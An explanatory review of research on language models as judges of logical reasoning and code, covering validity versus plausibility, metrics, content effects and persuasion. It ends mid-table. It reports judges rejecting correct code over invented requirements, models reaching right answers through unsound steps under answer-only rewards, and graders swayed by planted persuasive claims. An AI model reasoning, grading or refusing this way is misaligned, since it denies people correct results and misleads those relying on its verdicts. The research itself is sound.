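# Language models as judges of logical reasoning: why they miss invalid steps, how they treat their own errors, and what helps

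## What does a language model do when it grades reasoning, and how is its grading measured?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. People mostly use these models to answer questions and solve problems, but they also use them to grade solutions. A model used this way is called a judge ("LLM-as-a-judge" in the research literature). It reads a problem and a reasoning trace, the series of written steps from the problem to an answer, and returns a verdict on whether the reasoning is correct. People use models as judges because expert grading is slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set for which human experts spent over 500 hours labeling the steps of 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems, which is too much work to repeat for every solution a model writes.

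### The judge's task

Judging set-ups differ in their inputs and outputs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in treating the judge as a function. The inputs are the material to be judged (one item, a pair or a longer list), a criterion, and sometimes a reference. The output is a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation or advice. When the item is a piece of reasoning, the reference is usually a reference solution (a known correct one) or a marking scheme that lists what earns and loses points. Without a reference, the judge must rely on the problem and the reasoning trace alone.

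A judge can also work at different levels of detail. Pandit and colleagues set three tasks on the same material: label each step right or wrong, accept or reject the whole solution, and name the first step that contains a mistake. In the whole-solution task, a solution is acceptable only if every step is right, the same standard as for full marks in a competition.

Such verdicts are used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models, so a judge's errors there become errors in published rankings. They are also used to choose among several solutions that a model has written to the same problem. A third use is in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards text that gets a higher reward. The reward can depend on the final answer alone or on each step, and *VeriGate* (2026) compares the two. An answer-only reward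 is hard to exploit when the answer check is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Step-level rewards usually come from a process reward model, which has learned to score steps, and its scores can be biased or exploitable. A proof often has no short final answer to check, so a judge has to assess its steps.

### Truth, validity, soundness and plausibility

"Does this reasoning hold up?" can mean several things. Suppose every route 9 bus stops at the hospital, the bus at the kerb is a route 9, and the bus behind it is a route 4, which also stops at the hospital. Here are four short arguments about these two buses.

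| Argument | True conclusion? | Valid step? | Sound? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every route 9 bus stops at the hospital. This is a route 9 bus. So it stops at the hospital. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B. Every route 9 bus stops at the hospital. This bus stops at the hospital. So it is a route 9 bus. | yes | no | no | yes |
| C. Every route 9 bus runs on milk. This is a route 9 bus. So it runs on milk. | no | yes | no | no |
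| D. Every route 9 bus stops at the hospital. The bus behind is not a route 9 bus. So it does not stop at the hospital. | no | no | no | yes |

A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the premises it uses are true. Argument C is valid, even though it is absurd. Argument B is invalid because its premises allow for a bus on another route that also serves the hospital. An argument is sound if its steps are valid and its premises are true, so only argument A is sound. A statement's plausibility is how likely it is to be true in the real world, whether or not it follows from other statements.

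B is hard to judge because every sentence in it is true, it reads well, and its only error is the "so". A judge that goes by plausibility will pass B and fail C, even though the step follows only in C.

The grading instructions matter because "correct" and "valid" can mean different things. Under the rules of Pandit and colleagues, a step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong even if it follows logically from that mistake. If a question states that Einstein died in 1955 and a step says 1965, the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) calls the step ungrounded because it uses a wrong fact, though the inference may still be valid. If a trace skips a step, the next one may be hard to follow, which the survey calls "incoherent", but still valid because it can be deduced from what came before.

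### Right answers from wrong steps

Much of the training of recent reasoning models checks only the final answer. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with the known one, and training reinforces the whole text that led to a match. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, studied what happens to the steps. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They then had a larger model, GPT-4o, translate the solutions into first-order logic and tag false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic slips and badly formatted answers. A solution with no tags counted as "coherent", a weaker property than being valid throughout.

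Of the problems the model solved only after training, about 85% had a trace that reached the right answer and in which GPT-4o tagged no errors. The share was 96% for problems the model solved both before and after training. For the rest, the model's answer was right but GPT-4o tagged an error in its reasoning.

That illustrates the point, but the count is weak because GPT-4o's tags were accurate on only 57.8% of a set that humans had annotated. Some tags also concern omissions. In one worked example from the instructions, a buyer pays $54,000 for 3,600 acorns, and the trace gives the price of each as $15 without showing the division. The instructions class that as a misapplied rule, although the figure follows. Samineni and colleagues warn that local coherence does not guarantee validity, which is true by definition. But they checked for coherence only where the answer was right, so their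 experiment cannot show how often a trace has clean-looking steps and a wrong answer.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Four people read solutions from a model trained with rewards only for correct final answers, and found six recurring ways of reaching a right answer through bad reasoning. One is to test a few cases and declare a universal rule. Another is numerical coincidence, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get the correct answer, 1/4. The "miracle step" of the title is a jump from confused working straight to the right expression.

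They then took 32 questions on which that model's right answers had all rested on unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 4 rested on unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These are not rates for ordinary use because of how they chose the questions. They do show that the problem isn't confined to small models. The same survey of reasoning traces also cites a 2024 benchmark in which invalid traces behind correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

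Recall may be part of the explanation. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other kinds of unsound solution. A model that can produce the answer without deriving it still receives a reward that depends only on the answer.

### Scoring the judge

To measure a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from human experts. Two rates summarize most of the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong items that it rejects. The remaining correct items are false rejections, and the remaining wrong items are false acceptances, which let bad arguments through.

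Two common summaries combine them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either rate is low. Both formulas work for single steps and for whole proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), for example, uses balanced F1 for accept-or-reject verdicts on complete proofs.

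A judge that accepts every step shows why plain accuracy is inadequate. In Hard2Verify, human experts marked 1,080 of 1,860 steps (58%) as correct. Such a judge agrees with the experts on all of those and on none of the other 780, so its accuracy is 58%. Its TPR is 100% and its TNR is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, and its balanced F1 is zero. The ordinary F1 score, which differs from balanced F1, would be even more misleading than accuracy. It combines precision (the share of accepted steps that are correct) with TPR, ignores correctly rejected steps, and gives this judge 73%.

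The two balanced measures also differ for less extreme judges. A judge that accepts 90% of correct steps and rejects 40% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 65% and a balanced F1 of 55%. If both rates were 65%, it would score 65% on both measures. Neither measure shows which of the two rates is low, so readers worried about false acceptance will want to see the separate rates too.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a reason for preferring that measure when the aim is to compare models. If a share $x$ of a model's items is truly correct, the judge will report a share

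$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + (1 - \text{TNR})(1 - x).$$

If two models' true shares of correct steps differ by $\Delta x$, subtracting one equation from the other gives a reported difference of $(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1)\,\Delta x$. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals one less than twice the balanced accuracy. For example, if one model gets 70% of its steps right and another gets 60%, a judge that accepts 90% of correct steps and 50% of wrong ones will report 78% and 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, and both models look better than they are.

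Choosing a judge by plain accuracy can mean choosing the wrong one. In a case from Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless responses, which made up most of the set, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

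Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common correct items are, but the chance that an accepted item is correct does. If a judge grades 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and it accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is 90%. But it accepts 90 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

Marks on a scale need another measure, because giving 6 for a solution worth 7 is a smaller error than giving 0. The usual choice is quadratic weighted kappa. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) defines it as

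$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2 p_{ij}.$$

Here $D$ is the average disagreement between two markers, $k$ is the number of possible marks, and $p_{ij}$ is how often one marker gives $i$ and the other gives $j$. The squared fraction is the weight of that disagreement. $D_{\text{observed}}$ uses the frequencies in the actual marks, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ uses the frequencies expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each mark. On a scale from 0 to 7, a disagreement of one mark has weight 1/49 and a disagreement of seven marks has weight 1. Kappa is 1 when the markers give identical marks and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. A judge that gives every solution the same mark also gets 0, if the human marks vary.

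*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) follows the convention that kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement and higher values are "almost perfect". The study, which covers English school examinations, also compares the model's agreement with two examiners to the examiners' agreement with each other, a fairer target than perfect agreement. A judge can have a high kappa and still be consistently biased. If human marks are spread evenly from 0 to 6 and a judge adds one mark to every script, kappa is 0.89. Reporting the average signed error alongside kappa reveals this bias.

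### A three-part criticism and its sources

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *LogicGraph* (February 2026) that language models used to grade reasoning miss subtle fallacies because they have the weaknesses they are supposed to detect: "hallucinations, weak formal grounding, and systematic biases in self-correction". They say this in support of their own alternative, in which a model only translates each step into formal logic and a theorem-proving program, Prover9, decides whether the step follows.

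For a judge, hallucination would mean relying on something that is not in the text, such as an unstated premise. Weak formal grounding would mean that the verdict is not based on checking the inference. A bias in self-correction would be a consistent tendency, such as leniency, when a model reviews its own work. Wu and colleagues cite three papers for these problems.

In the earliest of these studies, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests for expert advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had two models answer them. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better answer in each pair. The judge agreed with the experts 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, where guessing would give about 50%. The experts agreed among themselves 75% and 72%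 of the time. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, or about one request out of 25.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates, or to an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, while the judge often overlooked such problems and praised detail. So a judge of that generation missed false or harmful content, which is close to the first charge but not quite the same, because failing to notice an error differs from inventing a fact. Neither the experts nor the judge graded deductions in this study.

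*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. One test compares scores with preferences: if answer X gets a higher score than Y, the judge should also prefer X when it sees the two side by side. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs failed. The other test looks for circles, where the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or for similar contradictions involving ties. With the same judge, 15.22% of groups of five answers contained at least one. Some of the failures in the first test come from the coarse scale, because when two answers both score 4 out of 5, any preference between them counts as a conflict, even though it may be reasonable. The circles are harder to justify. However, the questions were general chat requests, and the tests did not measure hallucination, although Wu and colleagues also cite the paper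 as evidence of it.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran similar checks on thirteen judges. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and showed each judge every pair in both orders. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs. When all six came from a single capable model, its rate rose to 25%, and GPT-5-Chat's was 44%. Human verdicts conflicted on 33% of pairs in a sample of the harder material, but different people saw the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between annotators as well as individual inconsistency.

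Two contradictory verdicts cannot both be right, so, as Feng and colleagues point out, a judge has made at least as many errors as the number of verdicts one would have to change to remove all contradictions. A lack of contradictions does not show that the verdicts are correct, however, since the judge that accepts everything never contradicts itself.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that gap directly in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They edited scientific claims to change either only the wording or how far the claim went beyond its evidence, for instance from "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered how far the claim went. The paper calls this a failure of "validity", meaning whether an instrument measures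 what it is meant to measure, which is separate from the validity of a reasoning step. Of the work discussed here, this study comes closest to testing the charge of weak formal grounding, since a judge that checked what a claim commits its author to should react when that commitment changes. However, it appeared six months after the LogicGraph criticism and tests overstatement rather than deduction.

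The three cited papers don't support the charge about self-correction, because none of them asked a judge to review or revise its own work. Feng and colleagues came closest, as a side effect of their design. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each harder question and was also one of the thirteen judges, so it compared its own answers with one another but never had to correct one.

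## Why do language models accept steps that do not follow?

The LogicGraph criticism lists weaknesses in judges but does not explain how they come to accept bad inferences. Research suggests three mechanisms. A judge may mistake a believable conclusion for a valid one, silently supply a premise that the argument left out (gap-filling), or accept a wrong answer because it comes with a persuasive explanation. Controlled experiments demonstrate the effects of believable conclusions and persuasive explanations. The evidence for gap-filling is thinner and comes mainly from one worked case.

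### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the content of the argument sways a judgement that should depend only on its form. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tests for the same effect in ten open models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families.

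The study used 1,280 syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories with "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". Premises can combine in 64 ways. The set covers every combination with ten groups of everyday terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a conclusion that is true in the real world ("plausible") and once with a false one. For example, "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats" is valid if at least one canine exists, even though its conclusion is false.

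Each model had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either straight away or after writing out its reasoning. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on one kind of syllogism, the content effect is

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}}\big)\Big].$$

Each bracket measures how much accuracy rises when plausibility points to the right verdict. A model that ignores plausibility scores 0, and a model that goes by nothing else scores 1. These are the accuracies (in per cent) of Qwen2.5-32B, the model that Bertolazzi and colleagues examine most closely:

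| Syllogism | Immediate verdict | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100 | 98.67 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.92 | 93.10 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.50 | 86.67 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.04 | 100 |

For immediate verdicts, the two bracketed differences are 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 points and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points. They average 34.81 points, so CE is 0.348. The model accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions but only 2% of those with false conclusions.

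Written reasoning removed most of this effect. It cut the effect to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate verdicts and from −0.006 to 0.147 after reasoning. The only model that did not improve was Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect for immediate verdicts (0.063) and nearly the same effect after reasoning (0.064). Plausibility therefore influences a judge that reasons before it answers much less than the immediate verdicts suggest, at least when the whole argument is three sentences long.

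When giving immediate verdicts, the ten models accepted an average of 20% of invalid arguments with true conclusions, against 7% of those with false conclusions. But they rejected 36% of valid arguments with false conclusions, so on this material the bias produced false rejections more often than false acceptances. When the models reasoned in writing first, the 20% and 36% error rates both fell to about 8%.

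### Validity and truth inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point in space. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model gave its answer, and averaged them separately for arguments that the model called valid and for arguments that it called invalid. Subtracting one average from the other gives a validity direction:

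$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}.$$

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, using a task in which the model labelled single statements true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, they computed directions for two other yes-or-no distinctions, harmful against harmless requests and broader against narrower categories. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

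The directions could be similar by coincidence, so the researchers tested whether they affected the models' verdicts. While a model was judging validity, they added the plausibility direction to its activations or subtracted it, whichever pushed against the verdict the model was about to give. They also used the validity direction to change judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where these changes flipped more than 75% of verdicts in both tasks. Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects.

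In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They subtracted a model's average activations in the truth task from its average activations in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 and accuracy barely changed (81.6% before, 82.2% after). In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. These are best cases, because the researchers tried many layers and several strengths and kept those that worked well.

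These results demonstrate the bias and a causal link between the two directions and the verdicts, but the link cannot be the whole explanation. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the content effect was much smaller, even though the directions were about as similar as when they didn't. Some of the similarity may also come from the words "valid" and "true" rather than the concepts, because the activations come from just before the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test why models mix up the concepts, but they suggest that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, so the text contains few that are valid but absurd.

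### Premises that the judge supplies

A typical problem in LogicGraph is a numbered list of facts and rules with a goal to prove, and a solution must cite the facts and rules behind each step. In the case that Wu and colleagues use to illustrate gap-filling, a model called QwQ-32B had already derived "Operational". It then combined this with a given fact, "Dispensers", and concluded "Controlled". The problem contains a rule that would justify the conclusion, but the step does not cite it. Abbreviating the three statements to $O$, $D$ and $C$, and writing $\vdash$ for "proves":

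$$O,\; D \;\nvdash\; C \qquad\text{but}\qquad O,\; D,\; (O \land D) \to C \;\vdash\; C.$$

The cited premises do not imply $C$ without the omitted rule. Prover9, which uses only the cited premises, rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it.

Another LogicGraph solution has the same kind of fault. Its premises are that a research team does its fieldwork in spring or summer, and that the team completes its study if it does the fieldwork in summer. The conclusion is that the team completes its study, but the solution doesn't address the spring case. A rule and a fact elsewhere in the problem together cover that case, but the solution cites neither. A reader who has them in mind could easily accept the step. Wu and colleagues found that relevant but incomplete premises were among the most common faults in the proofs that models wrote. A judge that fills in missing premises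 would therefore overlook one of the errors it is most likely to encounter.

The judges passed the "Controlled" step, and Wu and colleagues infer that judges favor plausibility over logical consequence and rebuild missing rules from the context or from their own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the judges checked whether "Controlled" follows from the problem as a whole, which it does. Many human markers would also accept a step with an omission this small, and doing so is an error only if the instructions require complete citations. Deleting the omitted rule from the problem and rerunning the judges would help distinguish the two explanations. Wu and colleagues report no such test, and they don't count how many false acceptances come from judges filling in missing rules.

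They also describe the opposite error. Here a solution drew a conclusion from three premises in one step:

$$R \lor M, \qquad R \to \neg I, \qquad M \to \neg I \qquad\vdash\qquad \neg I.$$

In words, the premises are that either $R$ or $M$ is true, that if $R$ is true then $I$ is false, and that if $M$ is true then $I$ is false. The conclusion is that $I$ is false. A proof by cases shows that the inference is valid, since $I$ is false whether $R$ or $M$ is true. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, called the step invalid. When the same model only translated the step into Prover9's language, Prover9 confirmed that it was valid. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges struggle when a step compresses several logical moves, but this too is an interpretation of a single example.

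### How far the judges agreed with people

Their broader evidence is a comparison with human labels. The figures below are the percentages of verdicts that matched those of human annotators, for single steps and for whole proofs:

| Method | Steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.25 | 71.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as judge | 87.19 | 83.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.11 | 83.91 |
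| Gemini 2.5 Flash translating for Prover9 | 97.57 | 94.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating for Prover9 | 98.80 | 95.22 |

The first and last rows are the most informative because they use the same model. It disagreed with the annotators on about 23% of steps when it judged them itself, and on about 1% when it translated them for Prover9 to check. The formal pipeline did this without the reference solutions that the judges were given.

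The comparison favours the pipeline in one respect, because every LogicGraph problem began as a set of Prover9 formulas that a language model turned into English, and the pipeline's translator saw examples pairing such formulas with their English versions. Ordinary written arguments don't start as formulas. The human labels also have weaknesses. The annotators were four graduate students who co-authored the paper, and the paper doesn't say how many steps or proofs they labelled, or how many of the disagreements were false acceptances rather than false rejections. Wu and colleagues take the results to suggest that formal checking catches fluent but invalid reasoning, but these figures alone don't show which kind of error it prevents.

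### Persuasive explanations

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, measured how a judge's scores are affected by persuasive text that has no bearing on whether a solution is right. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, that about 93% of people agreed with it, or that it matched reasoning the judge had approved before.

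The largest increase from a single sentence was 8%, when GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19 after an appeal to its past judgements. GPT-4o's average score instead fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and it fell most (by up to 6.5%) when the sentence cited majority opinion. Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that all the judges are vulnerable is true only in the sense that some sentences raised some scores for each of them. The starting scores are more striking than the changes, because the four judges with detailed results gave these wrong solutions averages between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 without any persuasion, although part of that may be fair credit for the correct steps.

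Hwang and colleagues tried two remedies on one judge, Qwen2.5-14B. Telling it to ignore persuasion helped against some persuasion techniques but not others. Asking it for written reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the judge often repeated the persuasive claim in its own justification. Reasoning mostly helped in the syllogism experiments, possibly because the model had only the inference to reason about, whereas the text Hwang and colleagues used also contained an argument for a high score. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since they tested the remedies on only one judge and one benchmark.

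Real solutions rarely include flattery or fake endorsements, but they often include explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept each answer the same but presented it with no explanation, a plain justification, the reasoning that a model had written along with the answer, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

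| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Written reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

Plain justifications lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and written reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion lowered it by 12.5, so it added nothing on average. Rejection of right answers also fell, by 10.7 to 11.6 points, so the judges became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

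Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates willingness to accept from the ability to tell right from wrong. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $r$ the share of right answers that it rejects, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(w) - z(r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(w) + z(r)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the judge accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages, $c$ falls from −0.46 with no explanation to −0.84 with plain justification, while $d'$ barely changes (0.54 and 0.61). Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated both for each judge and then averaged, and the change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero. Balanced accuracy falls only from about 59.6% to 58.6%, because the extra right answers accepted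 nearly offset the extra wrong ones.

In two controls, generic text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 much stricter. The effect therefore came from text that supported the particular answer, not from the length or mere presence of an explanation.

Judges can also accept a wrong answer when they know the right one. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to the same questions when the answers came without an explanation, but only 77% when they came with a persuasive argument. An instruction to judge conservatively raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by one point, so the same prompt does not help every judge.

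The effect was largest in open models, where rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points when answers came with explanations. Two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although Luna showed the usual effect on a separate set of images. The experiment tested perception rather than deduction, since an answer was wrong when it didn't match the image. It shows that an explanation can raise acceptance of a wrong answer. It is reasonable to infer that the same happens with an invalid step in a proof, but a different experiment would be needed to show it.

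People are open to the same influence. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people and 17 language models to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a scale from 1 to 5. When an argument written by GPT-4o supported an answer that the benchmark counts as wrong, human ratings rose by almost half a point and the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0. Arguments against the benchmark's correct answer lowered both groups' ratings by more than a point. These changes need not be mistakes, because plausibility, unlike the validity of a logical step, is a matter of degree and can depend on circumstances that a reader had not considered until an argument pointed them out.

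### Explanations fitted to a verdict

Judges usually explain their verdicts, and a convincing explanation makes a verdict easier to trust. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether such explanations reflect the text under review. In most of the experiments, a language model wrote two versions of a summary with the same content but different wording. Five small open models then judged which was better and explained why. They saw the same summaries sometimes without labels and sometimes with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older, extractive program.

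With an ordinary prompt, the judges almost never called the two summaries equal, even without labels. When they learned after judging that the labels were the wrong way round, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Explanations changed even when the verdict did not. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations for unchanged verdicts echoed the label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models.

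Tapwal and colleagues also report how different the explanations became overall, with values of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). By the paper's formula, values that high would require two explanations for the same pair of summaries to point in broadly opposite directions in the space used to compare meanings. That is hard to believe, so the label-echoing figures are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

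A stricter procedure helped. The judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each with a quotation or reference, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and ranked them by score. This way, it called the equal summaries equal in 82% to 94% of cases and changed its verdict after the correction in 5% to 22%. When the judge was just told to consider the same four criteria, it still changed its verdict in 76% to 82% of cases.

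These results show that irrelevant labels can change both a judge's verdicts and its explanations. Despite the name "rationalisation", they don't show that the judge reaches a verdict first and invents reasons later. The study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so it is unknown how far the results apply to logical reasoning.

### Judges that reject correct work

So far the errors have mostly run towards acceptance. In code review, they can run the other way. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 programming tasks, and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked for a verdict only, another asked for an explanation as well, and the fullest also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was "no". On HumanEval,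 a widely used set of programming tasks, the error rates (in per cent) were:

| Judge | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, fullest prompt | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
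| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

Every judge rejected correct programs far more often than it accepted faulty ones, and the fullest prompt widened the gap. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. On QuixBugs, a small collection of classic algorithms with bugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict. Asking Mistral for an explanation without a fix also made it more lenient on HumanEval. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

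The prompts behind these results asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. A language model writes its text in order, so the explanation cannot have changed the verdict, and the request for an explanation or a fix must have done so. In the syllogism experiments, the reasoning came before the verdict and could influence it. "Asking for reasoning" therefore covers two different procedures, and only the second lets the model work through the problem before it answers.

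The judges' explanations also connect this study to gap-filling. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejected programs by their main complaint. Almost half (48.2%) described a logic error that was not there, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that the task had never stated, 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and 11.7% misread the requirement. Inventing a requirement is similar to silently supplying a missing premise, because in both cases the judge adds something to the text. What it adds determines whether its verdict is too lenient or too harsh. Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a short written requirement can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution follows only one of them.

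The explanations did not always support the verdicts, either. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the two, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of these, the review rejected the program but the explanation described it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews had 147 contradictions, and 88% of these accepted the program and then listed defects. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a faulty program, its explanation nearly always matched the symptom, often just incorrect output, but identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

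Running the code corrected many of the wrong rejections. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. They overturned the verdict if the original passed and the fixed version did no better. Averaged over the five judges, wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while acceptance of faulty code rose slightly for most judges. The procedure relies on the same kind of tests that define a correct program in these benchmarks, and a judge reading a proof or an argument usually has no such tests.

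## How often do judges miss a wrong step?

On hard competition mathematics, the strongest judge in the newest comparison missed 17% of wrong steps, and the other twelve judges missed between 38% and 66%. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested these thirteen models one at a time on Hard2Verify, the set of 200 competition solutions with an expert label on every step, before combining them into panels. These are the results for seven of them, in per cent:

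| Judge | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5 | 89.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 89.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 | 90.3 | 69.5 |
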